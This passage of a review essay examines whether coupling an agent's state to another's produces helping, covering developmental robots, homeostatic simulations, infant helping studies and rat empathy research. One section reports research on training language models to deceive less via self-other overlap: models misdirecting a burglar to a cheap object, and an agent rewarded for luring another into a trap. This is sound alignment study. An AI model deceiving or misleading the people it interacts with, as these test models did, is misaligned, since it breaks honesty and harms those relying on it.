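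The program also compares less well with infants than he suggests. He likens its progress to that of children, who at 14 months help mainly with objects that are out of reach. Those children hand the object over and almost never keep it, but the program fails at this kind of help, which is the first to appear in infants.

Nagai acknowledges the problem and attributes it to the robot's undifferentiated representation of self and other, which is also what is supposed to make the robot act on another's failure. She writes that if a person tries to pull a car towards himself, the robot would pull it towards its own body. The iCub trials did not include such a case.

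### Predicting the result instead of the act

One proposed solution is to have the robot predict the state of the world after an action, then bring that state about by whatever means it can. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada described this idea in 2015 in *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots*, before testing it. For the woman and the mug, the predicted state would be that the mug is touching her hand.

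This only works if the state specifies her hand. A robot that doesn't distinguish between hands could achieve "mug in hand" by grasping the mug itself, as before. The 2015 proposal treats other people as objects in the scene, so the robot could track one particular hand without representing it as belonging to someone with goals. But it would still have to distinguish that hand from its own, which is a simple form of self-other separation.

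Even then, the state does not determine what the robot should move. In Baraglia and colleagues' example, the robot has learned to bring two objects together and applies this to a person's hand and an object. Its plan begins by moving the hand towards the object, so a robot that followed the plan literally would take hold of the person's hand and drag it there.

In his thesis, Baraglia tested state prediction with a larger robot, a PR2, which worked at a table with 18 people to arrange bowls, balls and other objects on a tray. He concludes that differences in perspective no longer affected the robot. However, a ball in its proper bowl is the same result whoever put it there, and none of the tasks was like the mug, where success depends on who ends up holding the object. The designers also gave the robot the goal of each task, so it didn't need to infer one from a failed action.

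### A helper that keeps the two apart

*Affordance-Based Altruistic Robotic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Imre, Oztop, Nagai and a colleague, 2018) describes a more flexible helper, a two-armed Baxter robot. The robot first pushes and grasps objects to learn their affordances, meaning what it can do with them. For example, it can put things in a basket or stack a box.

When a person moves a hand over the table, the program compares the hand's path with the path it predicts towards each object, then uses the objects' affordances to narrow down the goal. If someone is moving a ball towards a basket and a cup lying on its side, the program predicts that the ball will go into the basket, because a ball placed on the cup would roll off and leave a scene that is hard to predict.

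When a person's hand stops making progress, the robot plans its own action to produce the predicted effect. In one task, a person holds a toy tomato and wants to put it in a box that is too far away. If the person brings the tomato within the robot's reach, the robot takes it and puts it in the box. If the robot can't reach the tomato, it pushes the box towards the person, who can then put the tomato in. In both cases, the robot's action differs from what the person was doing.

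This robot's designers built in a separation between self and other, so its ability to help does not depend on self-other indistinction. Its program labels any object that enters the scene from the side as a human hand, and it has separate modes for watching and acting. Pushing the box towards the person makes sense only because the program distinguishes what the person can reach from what the robot can reach. The mapping between self and other is still useful, since the robot uses what it learned from its own actions to predict the results of someone else's, but the separation is what avoids the perspective problem.

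Imre and colleagues also had to decide why the robot should take up another's goal. In their program, a gate keeps the predicted effect from reaching the part that plans movements until the person stops making progress. They compare the gate to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, working under the control of the prefrontal cortex. They suggest that adults normally suppress an automatic tendency to help, and that infants help because this control is immature. The robot shows that such a gate can work, but not that infants have one or that adults who help have merely failed to suppress the tendency.

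### Waiting for somebody to fail

A robot that acts on prediction error can help only after something has gone wrong. Baraglia's study with the PR2 compared three ways for the robot to start helping: waiting for a large error, acting whenever it could, and acting only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?"

Fourteen of the 18 participants liked the error-driven robot least, and only one liked it best. Thirteen preferred the robot that acted whenever it could. Participants described the error-driven robot as slow, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant". It moved between one and two objects per task on average, barely more than the one object that participants were not allowed to reach.

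This may reflect the settings more than the principle. The formula for the error-driven robot was

error = 0.3 · L · (t/4 − 1)

after simplification, where L is how reliably the robot detects the object, up to a maximum of 1, and t is the time in seconds since the current arrangement of the table first appeared. The robot acted when the error exceeded 0.8. Even with perfect detection, this takes about 14.7 seconds. A shorter delay would probably have made the robot more popular, but as the delay approaches zero the robot turns into the one that acts whenever it can, and it no longer needs an error to get it started.

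### When reducing error is not helping

Nagai and Baraglia make a claim about where the first helpful acts come from. They do not claim that their robots care about anyone. Nagai calls the motive non-social, and Baraglia writes that the mechanism offers no insight into sharing or caring. Some simple cases show how far the helpful acts would match those of someone who wanted the other person to be better off.

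Suppose a man reaches for a biscuit and then decides he doesn't want it. His hand stops, the prediction error rises and the robot finishes the action for him. Something like this happened with the iCub when a participant withdrew his hand and began a different action while the error was building up. The robot carried out the step it had predicted earlier. The error is the same whether a person can't finish or has chosen not to. The cue Imre and colleagues use, a hand that makes no progress, is just as ambiguous. A person could therefore also get a robot to do the work by pretending to be stuck.

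The problem is more serious when a toddler reaches for the handle of a hot pan. If a robot has often seen people reach for pans and then pull them closer, P is high, and the robot pulls the pan closer when the child can't. Neither version of the formula represents what will happen to her afterwards. If she reaches the pan herself, there is no error and the robot does nothing.

Nagai notes that a fuller theory would need inhibitory control to explain actions that do not always reduce prediction error. With such control, a robot could refrain from moving the pan. To make it move the pan out of the child's reach, its designers would have to give it a further goal, such as keeping her from getting hurt.

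The formula also works against people whose trouble is regular. Suppose that the 2014 program has seen four reaches, all followed by a grasp, and that it now keeps learning as it watches someone who always fails. After k failures, P is 4/(4 + k), so the highest possible error is

0.98 · 4/(4 + k)

This value is 0.79 after one failure, 0.65 after two and 0.56 after three. From the third failure onwards, the program would no longer help because it would have learned to predict the failure, so a person who always needs help would stop getting it. The designers avoid this by training the program only on successful actions.

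In the extreme case, the other person isn't trying to do anything. For example, a man may have been lying in bed in constant pain for weeks. A robot that predicts well would expect him to still be in pain an hour from now, and he would be, so it would have no error to reduce. A drug that relieved his pain would increase the error. A robot with affective coupling would have a reason to fetch a nurse, because his pain would keep adding to the robot's own need signal however well the robot predicted it.

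## Simulated agents and language models that separate perceiving from caring

Two simulation studies have tested whether affective coupling makes an agent help, and whether perceiving another's need is enough without it.

### A partner who can't reach the food

The agents in Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, have an energy level to look after. Living bodies keep quantities such as temperature near a set point, a process called homeostasis. An agent's drive, D, measures how far its energy is from the set point, and its reward is the amount by which an action lowers the drive:

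reward = β · (D before − D after)

where β is a constant. The agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

The simplest task is modelled on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High, with a drive of 0.05, or Low, with a drive of 3.00. At each step, an agent with High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it gets food. The possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the food, which sets its partner's energy to High. A run ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

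In the coupled conditions, the possessor's drive includes half of the partner's:

D = D(possessor) + w · D(partner), with w = 0.5

Yoshida and Man trained possessors 20 times in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Possessor observes partner's energy | Partner's drive enters possessor's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | No | No | Rarely passed food; short runs |
| Perception only | Yes | No | Rarely passed food; short runs |
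| Affective coupling only | No | Yes | Passed food often; long runs |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was Low; long runs |

The possessor helped its partner only when the two were coupled. Perception improved the timing of that help. Without it, a coupled possessor still kept its partner well, but did so by passing more food than the partner needed.

### What the coupling weight does

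The formula explains these results. Suppose the possessor is High and the partner is Low. If the possessor eats, neither drive changes. If it passes the food, the partner's drive falls by 2.94, but the possessor has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, which would raise its own drive by 2.94. With β set to 1, and looking only one step ahead, passing beats eating by

w · 2.94 − 0.1 · 2.94 = 2.94 · (w − 0.1)

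The table also includes an imaginary action that takes a partner from High to Low and does nothing for the possessor. Its reward is −2.94 · w.

| Weight w | Gain from passing food instead of eating | Reward for draining the partner | What the possessor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | 0 | Eats, and has no preference about draining |
| 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.15 | Eats, but avoids draining |
| 0.5 | +1.18 | −1.47 | Feeds the partner |
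| −0.5 | −1.77 | +1.47 | Eats, and drains the partner |

The sign of the weight w doesn't depend on how well an agent perceives its partner's need. The formula allows a negative weight, although neither simulation study tried one. An agent with a negative weight would also benefit from perceiving its partner's state accurately, because it could then choose when to do the most harm.

With w at 0, the possessor gains nothing by helping. Yoshida and Man calculated that an uncoupled possessor always does best by eating, and the perception-only result confirms this. The run ends if the partner starves, but a long run yields no more total reward than a short one if one ignores the discount on later rewards, because the rewards add up to β times the difference between the first drive and the last.

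Perception can lead to help when the helper has some other reason to help, as when a baker sees a hungry customer and sells him bread. In the simulation that came closer to this case, two agents moved around a field, and an accident could leave either of them unable to move until the other brought food. They still helped only when coupled. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so the prospect of receiving help in return was worth almost nothing to them. Agents that discounted future rewards less might have learned to trade favours.

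### Reading a partner's hunger

In these tests, the program gave the possessor its partner's true energy level. Animals have to infer such things from faces, posture and sounds, so Yoshida and Man used a fixed network to turn each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers that the other agent could see. The possessor had access to both its own energy and its own expression, so it could train a decoder to infer energy from expression. It then applied this decoder to its partner's expression.

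This works for bodily states roughly as a self-other mapping works for movements, and Yoshida and Man compare it to the mirror neuron system. The designers made the correspondence problem easy by giving both agents the same network for producing expressions. If the partner's expression when full had matched the possessor's when hungry, the possessor would have misread the partner as hungry.

They tested the decoder in a corridor with the partner at one end and the food at the other. Energy fell by 0.003 per step, a meal added 0.1, and the run ended if either agent's energy moved more than 1 away from the set point. A partner that started at the set point and got no food would last about 333 steps. The table gives the average run length in steps, with 95% confidence intervals.

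| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Perception of decoded energy only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

The perception-only agent with a trained decoder had learned from its own body how to read another's, but its runs lasted about as long as a partner would survive without being fed. So in this design, a mirror-like mapping for need did not lead the agent to help.

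Yoshida and Man were surprised that the untrained decoders partly succeeded, and suggest this is related to energy being a continuous quantity in this task. Perhaps some random decoders happened to output a smaller number after the partner ate, which would reward feeding even though the reading was wrong. The wide intervals are consistent with a mix of lucky and unlucky runs. In the coupling-only condition, the intervals overlap so much that training the decoder may not have helped, although it clearly did when the possessor had both coupling and perception.

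### Breaking the coupling

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, a single-author preprint, reproduces the distinction in a program small enough to inspect completely. The agent doesn't learn. It predicts how each possible plan would affect its own internal state and chooses the plan with the best score. Distress is the shortfall of energy below the set point, and the agent uses

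coupled distress = own distress + λ · partner's distress

In a one-step task, the possessor of the only food item starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The possessor switches from eating the food to passing it when λ reaches about 0.91. Without coupling, the possessor ends with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19. With λ at 0.95, they end with 0.54 and 0.44, so passing the food leaves the possessor with 0.25 less energy than eating it.

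The rescue task takes more planning. The possessor starts in the middle of a corridor that has food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in between. An uncoupled possessor fetches the food and eats it, while a coupled one carries it to the partner and passes it over at step 9 of 18. With coupling, the partner's final energy is 0.27 instead of 0.02, and the possessor's is 0.605 instead of 0.745.

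Sanyal then damaged the coupling, either by switching it off or by replacing the partner's energy with an incorrect value. Each change ended all helping in both tasks. A sham lesion, used as a control, left helping intact.

The result of the first lesion was almost inevitable because, as Sanyal acknowledges, setting λ to 0 removes the only route by which the partner's state can affect the choice of action. Giving the agent an incorrect signal is more informative because it shows that an extra number in the distress formula is not enough to produce help. Still, the result must depend on which incorrect value the agent receives, since a false report of severe hunger should make it feed a partner that is already full.

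Coupling did not guarantee rescue either. When moving and staying alive used little energy, a λ of 0.25 was enough for a rescue in the corridor. At medium and high energy use, no λ up to 1 led to a rescue in the time available.

### Where would the coupling come from?

In both studies, the designers built in the coupling between the agent's state and its partner's. Sanyal stresses that the program has no separate term for the partner's welfare, because the partner's distress enters the agent's own state before it plans. In Yoshida and Man's formula, this distinction makes no difference, because the reward for lowering the combined drive equals the reward for lowering the agent's own drive plus w times the reward for lowering its partner's. The studies show how an agent behaves once it has such a combined drive, but not that blurred vision, Hebbian learning or being imitated would produce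 one.

Self-other indistinction could conceivably make an agent care about others, since an agent that can't tell another's meal from its own might value both. Suppose it values its own meals at 10 and, because the two look similar, another's meals at 4. Each time the other eats, the agent gets no food and its reward is 0. If it corrects 20% of the error each time, the value falls to 3.2, then 2.56, and after ten meals to 0.43. Critics of relying on such overlap have argued that valuing another's meal is a mistake in terms of the agent's own reward, and that learning will correct it. A brain might have some mechanism that prevents the correction, but the explanation would then have to include that mechanism.

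Even a coupled agent may not be motivated by its partner's welfare. If the possessor, with w at 0.5 and a partner in the Low state, could block the partner's signal while eating the food itself, its drive would fall by 1.50. Passing the food lowers its drive by only 1.18 on average, so an agent looking one step ahead would do better to block the signal and eat. The simulations didn't include this action, so they can't distinguish an agent that wants its partner fed from one that wants its own distress to stop.

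### Making "you" and "Bob" more alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio tried to make language models more honest by reducing the difference between how the models process themselves and others. They took the idea from brain research on empathy. Their training partly removes a self-other distinction that the model already has, whereas the Osaka robots started without one and developed it.

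The training uses pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whom they refer to. One tells the model that it plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. The other says the same of someone called Bob. A language model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer of its network. The team took the activations from one layer for both prompts and trained the model to reduce the average squared difference between them:

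loss = (1/n) · Σ (self activation − other activation)²

If the lists were (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), the loss would be (0.16 + 0.64 + 0)/3, or about 0.27. The loss has no term for honesty or the right answer.

In the main test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room holds a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. Both want to steal the expensive object. Bob asks where it is, and the model's answer counts as deceptive if it points him to the cheap one. Test prompts used different objects and rooms from the training prompts. The team also tried two less similar scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers.

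| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, before → after | Escape room, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 100 → 99.7 | 98.8 → 59.2 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 100 → 0 | 98.8 → 6.6 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 99.6 → 0 | 100 → 0.5 |

These effects are large and carried over well to new scenarios in the two bigger models. Scores on a general ability test fell slightly for those two, from about 8.9 to 8.4 or 8.5, and stayed the same for Mistral. However, the starting rate seems to depend on the details of the test. An abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS conference site gives Mistral's rate as 95.2% before training and 15.9% after. All three models are also far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

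The team compared its method with a prompt asking for honesty, which is a weak baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers would be a better comparison. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model towards honesty made it lie less often, without trying to align self and other. The evidence from a second model was weak, with a drop from 21% to 17 or 18% and intervals that included a possible increase. Still, a model can become less deceptive without being trained for more self-other overlap and without caring more about anyone.

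### Concern, or similar processing?

The burglar results have a simpler explanation than concern for Bob. A model trying to get the expensive object would name the room that contains it if asked to suggest a room to itself. If training makes the model process the prompt about Bob in much the same way, it will give Bob the same honest answer, whether or not it cares about him.

Because the model and Bob want the same object, the test can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would have Bob look for the cheap object. A model that cared about him, or was merely honest, would direct him to it, but one that treated him as a copy of itself would send him to the expensive object. The helping program had a similar problem when it grasped the mug instead of handing it over. Critics have raised the same worry about overlap training, objecting that a person who asks for coffee doesn't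 want the assistant to get itself one. To tell honesty from concern, the team could put the object Bob wants in a room with a rotten floor and see whether the model warns him.

The team checked that the models could still tell themselves from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always correctly said where Bob would think it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time. This rules out complete confusion, but it doesn't show whether the overlap would cause mistakes when Bob wants something different from the model.

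The team's other experiment fits the simpler explanation even better. A red agent follows a blue agent because only the blue one has information about which of two landmarks is the goal. The designers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark, where it gets trapped. Then they kept that reward and added overlap training, which trained the blue agent to have more similar activations when the red agent was out of view and when they placed it in view. A second loss term kept the blue agent's movements close to the original agent's, to preserve its abilities. Afterwards, the blue agent behaved much like an agent that had never been rewarded for deception.

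But making these activations alike makes the blue agent respond less to the red one. If the blue agent ignores the red agent following it, it will head straight for the goal, which benefits the red agent. If the red agent were trapped and needed the blue one to turn back, this insensitivity would be a disadvantage. The reduction in deception therefore seems to reflect indifference to the red agent more than concern for it.

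### Does more overlap explain the improvement?

If self-other overlap makes models honest, models that become more honest should also show more overlap. Carauleanu and colleagues measured the average difference between self and other activations across one type of layer in each model. It fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys, but stayed at 0.527 in Gemma, even though Gemma's deceptive answers had fallen by 90 percentage points. The team then measured Gemma's attention layers, the type it had trained, and found that the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. Overlap in Gemma therefore increased in the trained layers but not in the other type measured.

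*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later used the same kind of loss for a different purpose. Language models wrote examples that followed or broke a given principle, then judged them without seeing the original instructions. Their judgements often didn't match what they had set out to write. The team then trained three small models to process their own texts and outside texts more similarly. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this improved their recognition of violations by 5.1, 18.3 and 3.7 percentage points. But for the model with the largest gain, a control that only gave different weights to the two kinds of example scored just 0.3 points lower.

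Greater similarity between the two kinds of activation did not explain the gains. In that same model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the distance between them by 33% and overlap training by 37%, yet the two methods' results differed by 18.3 points. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the distance as a correlate of consistency, not its cause. Their task also does not involve anyone's welfare, so the loss is better understood as a general way to make two kinds of processing more alike than as a source of concern for others.

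Language models can also represent a person's feelings without responding to them appropriately. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that a model's middle layers contained information about a user's emotion, but only some of it carried over into the reply. The loss was greatest for negative emotions. The paper suggests that a reply can seem empathetic because the model learned a cheerful style in training. A kind reply is therefore weak evidence that the model has registered the person's distress, and even weaker evidence that the model is moved by it.

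### Finding the self and the other

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, object that overlap training relies mainly on intuition and works only if researchers correctly identify which activations represent the self and which represent the other. The 2024 experiments support this objection. In the language models, "self" meant the activations for a prompt containing "you", while in the blue agent it meant the activations when nobody else was in view. Neither is obviously a representation of the self, and the two may have little in common. The self and other prompts differ in grammar as well as in whom they are about. The objection casts doubt on self-other overlap as the explanation for the drop in deceptive answers, but not on the drop itself.

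Kuhn and colleagues propose that a system should look for other agents by assuming that something like itself is acting in part of its surroundings, then checking whether that assumption predicts what happens there. In their test, an agent first learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. The agent then watched another agent head for a corner while a decoy moved at random. To predict what would happen next, its network estimated what an agent would see, value and do, with a penalty for straying far from what it had learned in the food game. After 35 rounds, its imitation of the corner-seeking agent performed almost as well as that agent and far better than a random walk.

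The network had therefore learned from the purposeful agent despite the decoy, which is a step towards detecting agents without labels. However, the researchers chose a similar starting agent by hand and tested only one genuine agent and one decoy. They describe the task as "purely epistemic" because the system works out what another agent is trying to do but doesn't help it.

They leave the caring to future work, in which the system would combine its own policy (its way of choosing actions) with the other's:

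joint policy = f(own policy, other's policy)

They suggest that such a system would tend to care for other agents, but whether it does depends entirely on f. If f ignores the other agent's policy, the system understands the other agent but does nothing for it, like the possessor with w at 0. If f works against that policy, the same understanding makes the system a better opponent. The proposal includes a method for learning the other agent's policy but not for choosing f.

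## Whether sharing another's state makes people and animals help

Yoshida and Man's agents helped a partner only when their designers had coupled the agents' states to the partner's. Infants begin to hand people things soon after their first birthday, but this behaviour alone does not show why they help. A child may pick up a pen that a man has dropped because she feels for him, because she wants to see his action completed, or because she wants to join in.

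### What infants help with

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) showed 24 infants aged 18 months a man who ran into trouble in ten different tasks. For example, he dropped a marker and tried but failed to reach it, bumped into closed cabinet doors with his hands full, or tried to get a spoon out of a box through a hole that was too small, unaware of a flap in the side. Each task also had a version without a problem, such as throwing the marker down on purpose. Every infant saw five tasks with the problem and the other five without it. The man never asked for help or rewarded it.

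Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, then gave 14-month-olds the six tasks in which the 18-month-olds had helped. The first study also tested three young human-raised chimpanzees, with a familiar caretaker in the man's place.

| | 14-month-olds | 18-month-olds | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Tasks with reliable help | 3 of 6, all with objects out of reach | 6 of 10, of several kinds | Only those with objects out of reach |
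| Helped at least once | 18 | 22 | 3 |
| Average time before helping | 6.9 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The 14-month-olds helped in 28% of the trials in which the man had a problem, and in 39% of those in which he was reaching for something. At both ages, most acts of helping came in the first ten seconds, while he was still looking at the object rather than the child.

The versions without a problem show that the infants did not simply enjoy passing things to people. They do not rule out error reduction, because the infant has no unmet expectation when a man throws a marker away and leaves it there. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need* (2019) raises a related objection, that these comparisons do not separate a person's need from his interest in the object. It reports that preschoolers choose to help those who need it more, but infants don't.

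The order in which infants became able to do the tasks is a problem for the version of error reduction in Baraglia's robots. An infant who only carried out the predicted step would fail to hand over the marker, like the program that grasped the mug for itself, but would succeed in opening the cabinet. Instead, the 14-month-olds handed over markers but did not reliably open the cabinet. In a quarter of their helpful acts, they held on to the object for about six seconds on average before offering it to the adult.

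Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes a goal easy to recognise, and that the younger infants may not have understood the other tasks. This could explain why the infants left the cabinet shut, but not why they gave the marker away. Error reduction would lead them to do that only if they expected to see the marker in the man's hand in particular. In the spoon task, however, some of the 14-month-olds reached into the hole just as the man had, which fits simple copying.

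### Taking over a goal or sharing a feeling

In *The Emergence of prosocial behavior*, Paulus (2014) compares several explanations of why infants help. One is emotion sharing, in which the child is affected by another person's distress, feels concern and acts on it. Another is what Paulus calls goal alignment, in which the child recognises what someone is trying to do and adopts the goal as her own, whatever that person feels. Nagai's account fits with goal alignment and adds prediction error as the reason for acting. Paulus concludes that early forms of helpful behaviour rest on different mechanisms and motives, so comforting someone might depend on shared feeling even if fetching an object does not.

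*Toddlers' Prosocial Behavior* (Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell, 2010) found a difference of this kind in 65 children aged 18 or 30 months. Both age groups readily helped an adult to complete an action. The 18-month-olds found it harder to help with an emotional need and required more hints from the adult. Children of both ages found it hardest to give up something of their own. Goal alignment predicts that helping with actions develops first. But feelings are also harder to recognise than a reach, so the younger children may have cared without knowing what to do.

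If a child helped something without a human body, that would show she can help without matching the other's movements to her own. Kenward and Gredebäck (2013), in *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, showed 60 infants aged 17 months a yellow ball with fabric eyes, which a hidden experimenter moved with a magnet. The ball travelled along a barrier and then knocked into it repeatedly, as if trying to get through. Half of the infants saw a complete barrier, and the rest saw only its middle block, which the ball could have gone around.

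Infants lifted the ball past the barrier in 15% of trials when the barrier was complete and in 5% when it was not (p = 0.039). The effect is fragile, since 12 of the 30 infants in the first group and seven of the 30 in the second did it at least once, a difference that would not be significant by itself. Kenward and Gredebäck prefer to call the behaviour helping partly because earlier studies had found that infants evaluate helpful and unhelpful shapes. That support has since weakened, because infants chose the helpful shape only about half the time in a replication by dozens of laboratories that Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published in 2024.

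If the infants were helping, they did not need a self-other mapping, because the ball had no arms and did not lift anything. Baraglia and colleagues cite the result as a sign that something other than empathy can motivate helping. The result also fits poorly with their own program, which carries out the step it predicts the other will take. The ball knocked at least five times before an infant could reach it, so a predictor trained on those events would have predicted another knock. To help by reducing prediction error, the infant would have to expect the ball to get across because agents usually reach the places they head for.

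Kenward and Gredebäck suggest that the infants may have felt some empathy that did not depend on matching bodies, or that seeing an unfulfilled goal may have made them pursue it. They point out that this second effect, goal priming, should also have led the infants to repeat the knocking, which the infants rarely did. The infants helped the ball much less often than infants of about this age help people, so matching another's body could still contribute when infants help people.

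### When somebody else helps first

*Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, 2012) tested whether children help because they want credit or because they want the person helped. Only children who want credit should be disappointed when someone else helps first. Thirty-six two-year-olds watched a man drop the last can for a tower, or the crayon he was drawing with, and reach for it. Twelve of the children were free to help, and ten of them did. Parents held the other 24 back. Half of these saw another adult give the man the object, and the rest saw nobody help him.

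Each child then looked at a picture of bubbles while an eye tracker measured her pupils, which widen with arousal. Pupils were 11% wider than before the scene in the children who had seen nobody help, but only 4% wider in both the children who could help and those who saw another adult help. Hepach and colleagues conclude that young children are motivated by "genuine concern for the welfare of the person in need".

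Error reduction predicts the same result if the child expects only that the man will grasp the crayon, because the error disappears once he has it, whoever gave it to him. A child who expected him to finish his drawing or tower should have remained aroused, because he did not go back to it.

Hepach and colleagues discuss the possibility that children want an incomplete sequence completed, and answer it with evidence from another experiment, which Vaish describes in Emotion Researcher's *Social Emotions and their Prosocial Functions in Early Childhood*. Children aged 18 months or 2 years saw one adult harm another, for instance by tearing up a picture the other had drawn. The victim kept a neutral face, but the children still showed more concern for her than for a woman nobody had harmed. Afterwards they were also more likely to help her, share with her or comfort her.

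Neither version of Baraglia's formula can explain this, because the error depends on what the person is doing now, not on what happened to her earlier. Emotional contagion does not explain it easily either, since the victim showed no emotion for the children to catch. The children apparently worked out that losing a picture is bad for the person who drew it. Perhaps they also watched the victim more closely after the harm and noticed her later needs sooner, but that would not account for the concern they showed at the time.

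A later pupil study, *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016), gave less clear results. It found that children became more aroused when one adult responded to another's need in the wrong way. Their arousal did not rise in a version without a social need, which counts against a general wish for order as the cause. In a separate experiment, children with wider pupils were faster to help.

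Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, object that pupils widen for many reasons, including surprise, attention and mental effort. They also point out that the faster children were not necessarily helping. Half of the twelve objects on the floor had nothing to do with the adult's task, and wide pupils predicted a quick response whether a child first picked up a useful object or a useless one. They think the children may have wanted to join in. This explains the experiment with twelve objects well, but is less convincing for the 2012 experiment, in which parents kept two groups of children from joining in, yet only the group that saw no help stayed aroused. Pletti and colleagues reply that a child may stop wanting to join in once someone else has resolved the situation. They also noted that nobody had directly replicated any of these pupil results.

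The motive for helping may change as children grow. According to the 2019 review *The Social Origins of Human Prosociality*, infants first join in other people's activities without meaning to benefit them, and develop that intention over the second year. If so, error reduction could contribute to the earliest helpful acts without explaining the toddlers' concern for a woman whose picture someone had torn.

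### Concern in the first year

Developmental psychologists long assumed that children don't feel concern for others until their second year, when they learn to distinguish their own feelings from other people's. Before then, they thought, infants would only become distressed themselves when someone else was. *The typical and atypical development of empathy*, a 2023 article, cites two findings in support. In one study, 24-month-olds showed concern for a crying doll but 12-month-olds did not. In another, two-year-olds who were better at distinguishing self from other responded with more empathy to a distressed child, even after the researcher adjusted for age.

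Davidov, Paz and colleagues disagree. In *Caring babies*, they observed how 165 Israeli infants reacted to others' distress at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months of age. They report that infants showed concern from 3 months onwards. Infants who showed more concern in one situation or at one age also tended to show more in others, with moderate consistency.

Two smaller studies also found that infants show concern before their first birthday but seldom act on it. *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011) reports that 37 infants showed modest empathy before their second year but rarely tried to help or comfort. *Early empathy development*, a 2025 study of 44 infants in Uganda and 49 in the UK, observed concern at 9 months in both countries, and occasionally comforting.

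The disagreement is partly about what counts as concern. A three-month-old cannot fetch a blanket for someone in distress, so researchers judge her concern from her face, voice and gaze. A worried look may express concern, or she may find a crying person interesting or unsettling. Markus Paulus's group in Munich, which dates concern to the second year, holds that it requires understanding and the ability to take another's perspective as well as a shared emotion, according to Medical Xpress (2024). In the group's study, infants whose mothers responded more sensitively to their needs showed more concern for a stranger in their second year, which suggests that social experience contributes.

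Even if Davidov and colleagues are right about three-month-olds, concern might still need some self-other separation. *Concern for others in the first year of life* (2013), an earlier review from the same group, claims only that concern does not depend on self-reflection. An infant with no idea of herself as a person could still register that the crying comes from elsewhere, much as newborns respond differently to their own touch and a stranger's. The studies of newborns' contagious crying are consistent with this. If concern does appear this early, it would also weaken the argument that the first helpers must have a non-social motive because they are too young to have a social one.

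### Rats that freeze when another rat is hurt

The most direct evidence of a shared state comes from single cells in rats. *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from a region that becomes active in humans both when they are in pain and when they see others in pain. Each rat watched another receive foot shocks. The observing rat also felt a painful heat pulse from a laser and heard a tone it had learned to fear.

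Of 59 cells that responded to the other rat's shocks, 28 also responded to the rat's own pain, 14 to the tone, and only three to both. The team then trained a program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the activity of 69 cells. Without further training, its estimates also tracked the laser's strength (r = 0.66). A program trained on the laser could not estimate shock strength from the same 69 cells (r = 0.13), but it could from the 11 that clearly responded in both situations. The two experiences therefore share part of a neural code, and the rat's own pain also involves cells that do not reliably respond to another's pain.

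Carrillo and colleagues suspect that Hebbian learning creates this match, as it does for the arms of the baby in the cot. A rat in pain hears itself squeak, so the sound becomes connected to its pain cells, and another rat's squeak can then excite them. Consistent with this, earlier work found that rats react strongly to another rat's shocks only if they have felt shocks themselves. But the squeaks may simply attract attention, and *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (2022) cautions that some of these cells might respond to any important event.

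To test what the region does, the team silenced it with a drug in six rats and gave eight others salt water. The drugged rats froze less than the others when another rat received shocks, but just as much when they heard the feared tone. The region therefore helps a rat react to another's pain, although freezing does not help the rat in pain. Carrillo and colleagues say that their experiments demonstrate emotional contagion, which can prepare the observer for danger, and that they did not test helping.

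In 2020, Julen Hernandez-Lallement, Christian Keysers and colleagues tested whether rats would avoid harming another rat. Each rat could press either of two levers for food. Once it preferred one, the researchers made that lever also shock a neighbouring rat. On average, rats then pressed it less, though some changed their choice much more than others. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex reduced this harm aversion.

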